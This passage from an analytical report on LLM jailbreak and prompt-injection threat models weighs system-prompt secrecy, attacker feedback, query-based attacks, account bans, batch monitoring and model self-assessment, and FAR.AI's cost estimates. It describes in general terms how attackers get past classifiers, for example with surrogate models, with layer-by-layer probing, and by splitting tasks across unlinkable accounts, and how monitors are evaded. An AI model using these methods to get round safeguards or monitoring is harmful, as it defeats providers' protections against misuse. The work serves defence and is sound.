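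Secrecy therefore helped MELON. When the attacker didn't know its design, 24% of attacks failed, compared with 5% when he did. An operator might reasonably want that extra protection, as long as nobody relies on it. Because MELON's design is public, the 95% success rate for informed attackers is the one to plan with.

### What ignorance costs the attacker

Not knowing the system prompt barely hinders someone who sends a direct harmful request, because the rule against his request comes from the provider. Knowing the travel company's instructions about refunds and check-in times would not help him, and might even distract him, since he could send the same request to any other application built on the model.

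A jailbreaker stands to gain more from reading the prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt may reveal exceptions to a rule, such as permission to go into detail for educational purposes, which an attacker can then use as a pretext. This is plausible, but their extraction scores do not measure how much knowing the exceptions improves a jailbreak. The benefit is also limited to restrictions written in the prompt. If a refusal comes from training or a separate screen, the prompt may not mention it, and a user can discover it only by triggering it.

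The hidden text matters most in direct prompt injection, because the attacker aims to defeat it or obtain it. Yet the attacker in Serpa and colleagues' test got the code from most models without knowing it beforehand. If an attacker can send repeated messages, hiding the prompt mainly gives them a reason to extract it first.

An attacker who uses indirect injection has a harder time, though not knowing the wording of the system prompt may be the smallest of his problems. He may also not know the names of the user and the model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark in which assistants with tools for email, banking and travel encounter planted instructions, tested how much those names matter. Compared with injections that used no names, those with the correct names had a success rate only about two percentage points higher, while wrong names lowered it considerably. An attacker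 who is unsure which model will read the injection therefore does better to leave the name out than to guess.

More recent work suggests that an injector would learn little from the system prompts of some current agents. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports 793 trials with agents that operate a web browser. In 140 multi-step trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded. The resistance persisted when the researchers cut the system prompt to almost nothing, so they conclude that it comes from the model's training. If they are right, a stranger who obtained the prompt would learn what the assistant is for and which tools it has, but not what makes it resist attacks.

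Zero successes in 140 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attacks were also hand-written or reproduced from earlier papers, so the test may miss attacks that a search tailored to the target would find. In MELON, such a search succeeded with or without knowledge of the defence.

Getting no answer handicaps the stranger more than not seeing the system prompt. A customer who fails sees the refusal and can rephrase, but the stranger can only send his email and wait to see whether any documents arrive. If they don't, he cannot tell whether a screen caught the message, the model ignored it, or the customer never asked about her booking. He can reduce this handicap by rehearsing on his own account, which is much easier than stealing the prompt. A threat model that lists only "no access to the system prompt" for him omits his more important limitation and how he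 might get around it.

### A screen that cannot see the prompt

The system prompt can also be hidden from the defence. Forough and colleagues define a user's message $u$ as a jailbreak if the model's answer to $s \parallel u$, the system prompt and the message together, breaks some clause of the policy. But GuardNet, the filter $G$, receives only $u$, even though whether $u$ is a jailbreak can depend on $s$.

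The request for a birthday poem violates the travel company's system prompt $s_1$ if $s_1$ restricts the assistant to travel, but it is exactly what a greeting-card company's prompt $s_2$ is written to allow. The filter computes the same $G(u)$ in both cases, so it must be wrong for one of the two companies, and more training data cannot fix this. An operator can avoid the problem by training a filter on examples labelled for its own application. That filter reflects the system prompt indirectly, but it can stop matching the prompt when someone edits it.

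Leaks pose the same difficulty. GuardNet defines a breach as any answer that reveals part of $s$, however short. Taken literally, that would include an answer that merely shares a common word with $s$. Applying a sensible version of the definition requires comparing the answer with $s$, which only a component that holds both can do.

Not seeing the system prompt matters more when a screen enforces the operator's rules than when it enforces the provider's. A request for help altering a passport breaks the provider's policy in both a travel application and a greeting-card application. DoubtProbe also works from the incoming prompt alone, which probably makes little difference for the harmful content it targets. The operator's rules, however, may exist only in the system prompt. PromptSleuth needs the intended task to detect a foreign one, and Wang and colleagues describe the system prompt as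 defining what the application may do.

A screen that reads the model's activations also picks up information from the system prompt, because the model processes it before the user's message. This can help the screen, but it can also skew its scores. Song and colleagues traced AISA's scores word by word through one harmful and one harmless prompt, and found that a system prompt encouraging general helpfulness pushed the scores towards "harmless" before the user's text began. In both examples, the scores then adjusted to what the user wrote. Their threat model assumes that the attacker cannot modify the system prompt, but an attacker with a developer account can write their own.

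A provider therefore has reason to treat the system prompt differently depending on whose rules the screen is enforcing. A screen that enforces the operator's instructions needs access to them and can trust them, because an operator who misstates its own rules mainly harms itself. When the screen enforces the provider's policy, it should treat the system prompt as text that an attacker may have written. Some system prompts contain information relevant to the policy, such as a statement that all the users are pharmacists, but the screen cannot verify this. A provider that wants to make exceptions based on such statements has to verify the operator outside the conversation.

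## What the attacker learns by querying the service

An attacker who cannot see the system prompt or the screen can still send prompts and see the responses. He learns something about the defences from each response, which he can use to improve his next attempt. How much he learns depends partly on the provider's choices, such as the wording of a refusal, and partly on how many attempts he gets before his account is closed.

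### Five levels of feedback

The table ranks what a service can reveal about one prompt, starting with what helps an attacker most.

| What the service reveals | What a failed prompt teaches the attacker | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Which parts of the prompt raised the score, and by how much | The provider, and everyone else if it publishes the model |
| Scores | Whether this prompt came closer than the last one | Mostly the provider |
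| Generated text | How the model understood the request, and how much of it the model answered | Any user whose prompt gets past the screen |
| The component that blocked | Which defence to work on next | Users of services whose refusals differ |
| Allowed or blocked | Only that the prompt failed | Any user |

Seeing scores helps an attacker most while his attack is still failing. If one prompt scores 0.97 and the next scores 0.91, the screen blocks both, but an attacker who sees the scores knows that his change helped. Without scores, the two failures look the same. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, this lack of feedback is the main difficulty in attacking a strong classifier, because the classifier blocks nearly everything an attacker tries at first.

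Researchers use "black-box" for more than one of these levels. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives its black-box attacker the model's text but no access to its internals or to the raw scores behind each word. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged the query. Two defences said to withstand black-box attacks may therefore have been tested against attackers with very different amounts of information.

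### What a typical service shows

A chat service shows the answer if the prompt passes and some kind of refusal if it doesn't. An attacker working against the model's own training therefore gets text to learn from, while one working against the screen usually learns only whether the prompt was blocked. A developer interface returns much the same, sometimes with the probabilities that the model, not the screen, gave to each word. Its bigger advantage for an attacker is that a program can send thousands of prompts through it.

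Many services unintentionally reveal more than the single bit. A model usually generates the wording of its refusal, whereas a screen typically returns a fixed notice, so the user can tell which of them blocked the prompt. If a streamed answer starts to appear and then stops, the prompt must have passed any screen that runs before the model.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a system with several layers of defence, including one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers, and attacked it with requests about catastrophic weapons. Existing attacks never succeeded. An attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded in 71% of cases, but it relied on knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt.

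A provider can withhold this information by giving every refusal the same wording and the same delay. Yin and colleagues' defence partly does this, because it releases none of the answer until the check on the prompt has finished. Checking the answer as well is slower. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a screen that checks the answer must either hold back the first words or show the user text that it cannot take back. Uniform refusals also hinder honest users. For example, a pharmacist who is told only "this request cannot be completed" doesn't know whether to rephrase, appeal or give up.

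Chained classifiers hide some of their decisions from the attacker. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first stage never refuses an exchange itself. The attacker sees only the second stage's verdict, so he cannot easily tell when the first stage flagged a prompt and the second cleared it.

### What open models give back

An attacker can recover some of the missing information by working on a surrogate model. If he runs an open classifier on his own computer, he can see its scores and internals and make as many attempts as he likes without alerting anyone. He then sends only the finished prompt to the real service. This works to the extent that the two classifiers make the same mistakes, which they often do because their developers train them on similar data for similar purposes.

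McKenzie and colleagues also measured this kind of transfer. They developed an attack on one system, without access to the target, and it succeeded against the target in 33% of cases. They achieved 71% with feedback from the target, but the transferred attack required no failed attempts that the target's provider could have noticed. Both figures come from systems the researchers assembled from open models, so a provider's private classifier may well resist transfer better.

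If the travel company screens prompts with an unmodified published classifier, such as Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, the attacker's surrogate is identical to the target. Every attacker then has the top level of feedback, however little the assistant's refusals reveal. Training the classifier further on the company's own examples would make the published version a less exact copy, but it would probably still be useful to an attacker.

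### An attack that used one bit per query

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had beaten two leading classifiers while seeing one bit per query. The attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, and the attack on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210. The resulting jailbreaks were universal, meaning they also worked on harmful questions that had not been used to develop them. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme.

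The prices cover only the queries, not the months the institute's researchers spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with their help. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop people with much less skill and time. The institute withheld parts of the method, and both companies have since added defences against it.

The researchers also worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. This was a large advantage, because the accompanying paper acknowledges that the attack "incurs many flags during optimisation". *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) is that paper. If the screen flagged only a tenth of 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after three flags, the attacker would need 22,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, they would cost far more than the $330 he spends on queries.

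So the result shows that hiding everything except the verdict does not make a classifier secure, though an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the attack for $330.

### How repeated attempts add up

Most attackers will not run an optimisation program. They will try one prompt after another, and a simple calculation shows how far that gets them. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

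$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ = 5% of passing the screen, an attacker has about a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and about a 90% chance in 45. A screen that stops 95% of attacks is therefore likely to fail at least once against anyone who spends an afternoon trying.

A ban limits $n$. If the provider closes an account after three flags, the attacker can fail only three times, and his chance of succeeding before the ban is about 14%. But with 15 accounts he can fail 45 times, which brings his chance back to 90%.

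Bans work much better with an accurate screen. If only 0.5% of attempts pass, an attacker has about a 1.5% chance of success with one account and about 20% with 15, and would need 154 accounts to reach 90%. Cutting the pass rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many accounts for the same chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. Sending the same prompt 45 times to a classifier that always gives it the same score amounts to one attempt. Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of an attacker's questions pass 10% of the time and the other half never pass. The average is still 5%, but an attacker who picks one question and tries it 45 times has only about a 50% chance of success, because half the time he has picked a question that cannot work.

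Even minimal feedback can help an attacker a lot. Sun and colleagues compared two attackers who saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. The one who followed a fixed plan completed 47.2% of his tasks, and the one who adjusted to the verdicts completed 99.4%. Both split forbidden tasks into harmless-looking parts, so the figures don't carry over directly to jailbreaks.

Accounts may not be independent either. If the provider can link the 15 accounts, it may ban the other 14 when it bans the first. The attacker's chance then falls back towards 14%, and improving it depends on how many accounts he can get that the provider cannot link.

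### How attackers get accounts

Attackers already misuse services through groups of accounts. In 2024 several accounts asked Anthropic's model Claude to write text for manipulating search rankings, wording their prompts to avoid the company's usual filters. The accounts appeared to be working together, according to a Platformer article quoted in the blog post *Clio* (2024). Spammers have thin profit margins, which suggests the accounts cost them little.

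More capable attackers also divide up their work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude against about thirty targets. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic recognised the attack only after combining evidence from separate sessions.

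Cases like these do not establish the price of an account. An account that requires only an email address costs almost nothing, while one that requires a phone number, a payment card or a passport costs more to obtain and replace. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker can create unlimited accounts. This is sensible for a service with free sign-up, but too pessimistic for one that verifies each customer.

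An attacker may also get in without signing up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which contractors rated Claude's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, in many cases poorly. An attacker with access to such a platform would not have needed 15 accounts.

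### Monitoring many queries together

A screen that checks each prompt separately treats the 45th attempt like the first. Batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many queries or accounts, can detect that the attempts are related. The UK AI Security Institute recommends it as the main defence against its own search-based attack, because such a search produces hundreds of thousands of related prompts.

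Anthropic's Clio, the tool that exposed the search-ranking accounts, is an early example. It extracts a few features from each conversation and analyses usage in aggregate (Axios, *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse*, 2024). That suits an investigator looking for new kinds of misuse, but a live screen has to decide while the user waits.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that works at that speed. An ordinary classifier first scores each request. The monitor then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so most users notice no delay.

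The monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. The researchers also let a team with full knowledge of its design attack it for two months, and found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. But its advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. They tested it with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider probably has far more.

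Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this design against attacks that search automatically for a jailbreak. When a classifier judged each prompt separately, the UK institute's attack succeeded on 77% of forbidden requests and an older attack, PAIR, on 80%. Grouping similar queries reduced those rates to 0% and 9%. The researchers then adapted the attacks to the new defence, and the success rates rose to as much as 100%. An adapted attack succeeded on 97% of requests when the attacker knew which model the defence used to compare prompts, and on at least 89% when the attacker had to guess.

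The grouping defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times as many as the simple classifier. The researchers got the system to block an additional 5.2% of harmless prompts by controlling 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic. A provider that blocks whole groups of similar prompts therefore gives attackers a way to deny service to other people. Using the groups to alert an investigator instead would avoid most of that harm but slow the response.

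These defences were built from general-purpose models with written instructions, and a provider could train better ones. Sun and colleagues identify a limit that training cannot remove. They study tasks that an attacker can split into individually permissible requests that harmless users also make. The attacker sends the requests from accounts that the provider cannot link and combines the answers on his own computer. The provider's records look the same whether one person collects all the answers or several unrelated people each receive one.

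A simplified case shows why retries make this worse. Suppose a task needs four answers, about the average in the researchers' benchmark, and the provider is willing to block 1% of harmless requests of the same kind. If it cannot tell the attacker's requests from harmless ones, it blocks both at the same rate. The attacker gets all four answers on the first attempt with probability $0.99^4$, or about 96%. If he can retry each blocked request once from a new account, the probability rises to $(1 - 0.01^2)^4$, or about 99.96%. The researchers prove a more general version of this result, in which the defender remembers every request and has unlimited computing power.

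The proof is less discouraging about detecting jailbreaks, because a jailbreak usually differs from anything a harmless user would send. For split tasks, the provider needs more than the conversation itself, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

All batch-level monitoring reduces privacy, because the provider must keep conversations in order to compare them. Some business customers insist that it keep none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one attempt at a compromise, which Anthropic opened for public testing in November. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. It presumably detects a rogue employee more easily than an attack divided among several companies.

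### Letting the model assess its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper way to produce the flags that such monitoring needs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judges each conversation immediately after it answers. The system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, and Claude replies with a brief assessment. The assessment states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation.

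The user never sees this exchange. It takes little computation because the model has already processed the whole conversation and the server still holds the results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) puts the extra computation at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, not the share of all misuse, so an attack that fooled both would not lower them. Still, the method has found things that others missed. 凤凰网 reports that it traced more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse to a single developer customer.

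Self-assessment performed much worse when the researchers used it to block attacks as they happened. The attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, which says this is because an attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the prompt until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs the method in the background. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and refers any organisation with several serious flags in a day to human investigators. Attackers don't see the flags, so they have no feedback to guide their rewording until the provider acts.

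The weak result may have another cause. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model the jailbreak has just fooled. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the jailbreak has not already fooled it. The published figures don't separate this problem from the effect of feedback, but O'Shei's suggestion to keep independent checks alongside self-assessment seems sensible either way.

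### Bans, identity checks and rate limits

Flags limit an attacker only if they have consequences. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of violations, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. The policy treats blocks by real-time safeguards separately, so Anthropic's practice is more flexible than the three-flag rule in the calculations above.

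A provider has good reason to be cautious about banning accounts for flagged prompts. Suppose that a screen flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and that a customer sends 1,000 harmless prompts over a year. The customer can expect one false flag and has about an 8% chance of three or more, so a rule that bans accounts after three flags would wrongly ban roughly one in twelve such customers. The risk would be higher for people whose work resembles misuse, such as toxicologists and security researchers, because their prompts are falsely flagged more often. Letting flags expire after a few weeks would reduce these errors, but it would also help a patient attacker.

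Bans are even less precise when the provider's customer is a company. Unless the travel company passes on an identifier for each user, the provider can only ban the man asking about passports by closing the company's account, which also cuts off thousands of other travellers. The identifier doesn't have to include a name.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade. Someone who must show a passport to open an account cannot easily open 15, although he may be able to buy or steal access to other people's. The checks also turn away honest users who lack documents or don't want to hand them over, and they leave the provider with sensitive records to protect. A provider can reduce these problems by verifying only users who want access to its most dangerous capabilities.

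Rate limits slow an attack without identifying anyone. With a limit of 1,000 prompts a day, the 660,000 queries of the one-bit attack would take 660 days on one account, but 22 days on 30 accounts. The limit would barely affect someone who needs 45 attempts. It would also be far too low for a busy operator, so providers have to give businesses higher limits, and an attacker can register as a business.

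## How skilled the attacker is and what an attack costs

Whether an attack succeeds rarely depends on money alone. The one-bit attack used only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, but experts had spent months developing it. An attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill with time, or for a lack of time with money, so a threat model has to include estimates of all three.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks separates an attacker's knowledge of the subject, such as hacking, from their skill at handling language models. A chemist may not know how to get a forbidden answer out of a model, and a skilled jailbreaker may not be able to tell whether the recipe he obtained would work. Screening mainly hinders people who are bad at handling models.

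### Five attackers to plan for

The figures in this table are rough planning estimates for a hosted model with several layers of defence, not measurements.

| Attacker | Time | Money | What a screen can realistically achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who pastes a public prompt | Minutes | An ordinary account | Block nearly all attempts, if the provider keeps up with what circulates |
| A motivated novice | Evenings over a few weeks | Under $100 | Prevent a universal jailbreak, though some single answers will get out |
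| An expert | Hours to months | Hundreds or thousands of dollars, plus his own labour | Make a universal jailbreak slow to find, and flag enough attempts for investigators to notice |
| A person using an AI model to write attacks | Days, mostly the computer's | Tens to thousands of dollars | Withstand known techniques and their combinations, and detect the volume of attempts |
| A state team | Months or years | No practical limit | Delay the team and leave a record of what it did |

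Once an expert posts a universal jailbreak online, anyone can use it for free until the provider patches it. So it matters how soon the provider learns of a new jailbreak, as well as how long one takes to find.

A novice attacker's main resource is persistence, and how much it helps varies widely between models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and attacks spread over several messages succeeded 11.16% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. The increase for Gemini 3 Pro was more than 54 percentage points, but against three Amazon models the longer attacks succeeded less often than the single-message ones. The success rate of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, and a customer of an application built on that model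 wouldn't know which mode the operator had chosen.

A state team may not need the hosted model, since it can run an open model on its own machines with no screen. If it wants the hosted model because that one is better, it can afford many accounts, stolen identities and full-time staff. An input screen will probably not stop such a team. Limiting what the model can do and whom the provider offers it to is more promising.

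The travel company's obvious attackers are the people who paste prompts and the motivated novices. The mailbox may attract more skilled attackers, because a method that works on one customer's assistant would work on thousands, and a criminal gang could use the stolen documents to recover an expert's fee.

### How long experts take

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of its weapons test to the public. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and one of them found a fully universal jailbreak.

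That is nearly two years of full-time work for one person, but the hours were spread across many participants, and the successful one spent only a small part of them. A few hundred enthusiasts on a forum could put in the same hours within days. The challenge is therefore much stronger evidence of how rare success was than of how much effort an individual needs to succeed.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes how long experts at the UK AI Security Institute took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. They broke the older one in about 10 minutes, with a public attack they already knew, and needed over 7 hours for the newer one. The team eventually jailbroke every model it tried. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the attacker's skill. These experts had two years' practice and a stock of earlier attacks, so a job that took them 7 hours might take weeks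 for somebody competent but new to the work. They had also improved over the period, so the increase probably understates how much stronger the defences became.

The times varied as much between types of request on one model as between models. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a published time for biology doesn't indicate how well the same service resists requests for fraud. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the improved resistance mainly to companies' investment in specific safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a competition the institute helped to run. Providers therefore can't rely on greater capability alone to prevent jailbreaks.

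Longer efforts have since failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested Claude Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks by 12 June. Anthropic still expected somebody to find one eventually.

### What public techniques can buy

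Expert hours are hard to compare because every team works differently. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against several companies' models and measured the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, most of them from papers, code repositories and forums. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request, 21 strengthen the attack, 17 change the form of the text and 6 are follow-up messages. The researchers generally rewrote the techniques because they expected providers to have patched against prompts that circulate word for word.

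The techniques combine in more than a hundred million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their flaws) chose another 500. The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain, so a jailbreak that worked only on cyber requests could qualify.

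To save money, the team first tested each combination on 8 requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on another 24, and only those that passed both rounds were run on all 72. Automated graders counted an answer as a jailbreak if it complied, was relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Humans also judged 600 answers. By their judgements, the graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

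| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost to one attacker, biology | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
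| Estimated cost to one attacker, each other domain | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 is the average cost per jailbreak: the team spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and found 63. An attacker needs only one, but he has to confirm that it works reliably, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. The estimates for a single attacker are higher because they allow for both.

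FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. That is again average spending, and the technical report's estimate for one attacker is $206. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Even the higher figures are under $600, which many individuals could afford, so the two weaker models are still cheap to jailbreak.

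Biology may have been harder because of screening. When the researchers sent plain requests with no jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before Gemini began to answer, and under 3% in every other domain. Grok's service blocked over 80% of the biological requests. These results are consistent with screening having stopped the random search where companies had built it. But screening can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's service blocked under 3% of the chemical requests in advance and the search still found no chemical jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its protection there must come from the model's training or from later checks.

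### What the expert added

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

Both searches found the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of these two models with a domain, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Most of the expert's advantage came from consistently using effective techniques and leaving out those that added nothing or made an attack worse.

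An attacker could learn much of what the expert knows by running a random search and seeing which techniques raise the success rate. The expert's knowledge therefore helps a lot at first, but less once the attacker has spent a few thousand dollars on queries. It made no measurable difference against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither the random search nor the expert-guided one found anything.

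### Putting a price on finding nothing

A search that fails still limits how common jailbreaks can be. Suppose that a share $p$ of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that $n$ random draws all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

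For 1,000 failed draws, $p$ is at most about 0.3%. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues turn that number into dollars with a formula that is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}$$

Their attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the rest on 103 requests, the number needed for reasonable statistical confidence that a combination clears the 75% bar. If the successes are near-copies of each other, the full formula gives a higher cost, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks. If there are no successes, the researchers put the statistical limit into the formula, which gives a cost of about $14,200.

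This is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try. It also depends heavily on how long the researchers searched. If they had tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the limit would have been about ten times higher, even though the models were the same. The figure is identical for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biological domain on the other two models, so it can't be used to rank them.

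Most importantly, the limit applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The one-bit attack was adaptive, and its queries cost $330 against an earlier Anthropic defence. The $14,200 figure does not rule out a similar price for a similar attack on Claude Fable 5.

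The estimates include the provider's charges for queries but not the price of replacing banned accounts, the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. The test covered text conversations but not agents that use tools. The graders required specific and relevant detail, but nobody checked whether the forbidden answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

### A minimum standard, and newer models

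FAR.AI used the study to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets an attacker operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other companies have already described and deployed, so a model that fails it can be broken by methods competitors already stop. Meeting the standard is much weaker evidence of security, for the same reasons that limit the $14,200 figure.

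A newer model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also withstood both searches. The ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

More recent models look better on other tests. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put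 Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31, against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between companies may therefore have narrowed since July.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December, which combines tests of whether models refuse harmful requests that use common adversarial techniques with tests of whether they still answer harmless ones. Like FAR.AI's study, the index is most informative about attackers who use existing methods.

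### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A defender needs to know both what it costs to find a jailbreak and what the attacker gains from it. A dispute over what attackers gain took a leading model offline for almost three weeks in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its faults.

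On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, under export control rules. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary programming.

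Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in use has such gaps.

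These tests are good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a few examples show only the minimum a jailbreak can do, and the same method might have worked on harder targets. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. But the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders have little to check the company's account against. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

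AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even narrow jailbreaks remain dangerous in high-risk domains. It also points out that outside researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. That makes disputes like this one harder to settle privately. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

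### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic also published a draft scale, written with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
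- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

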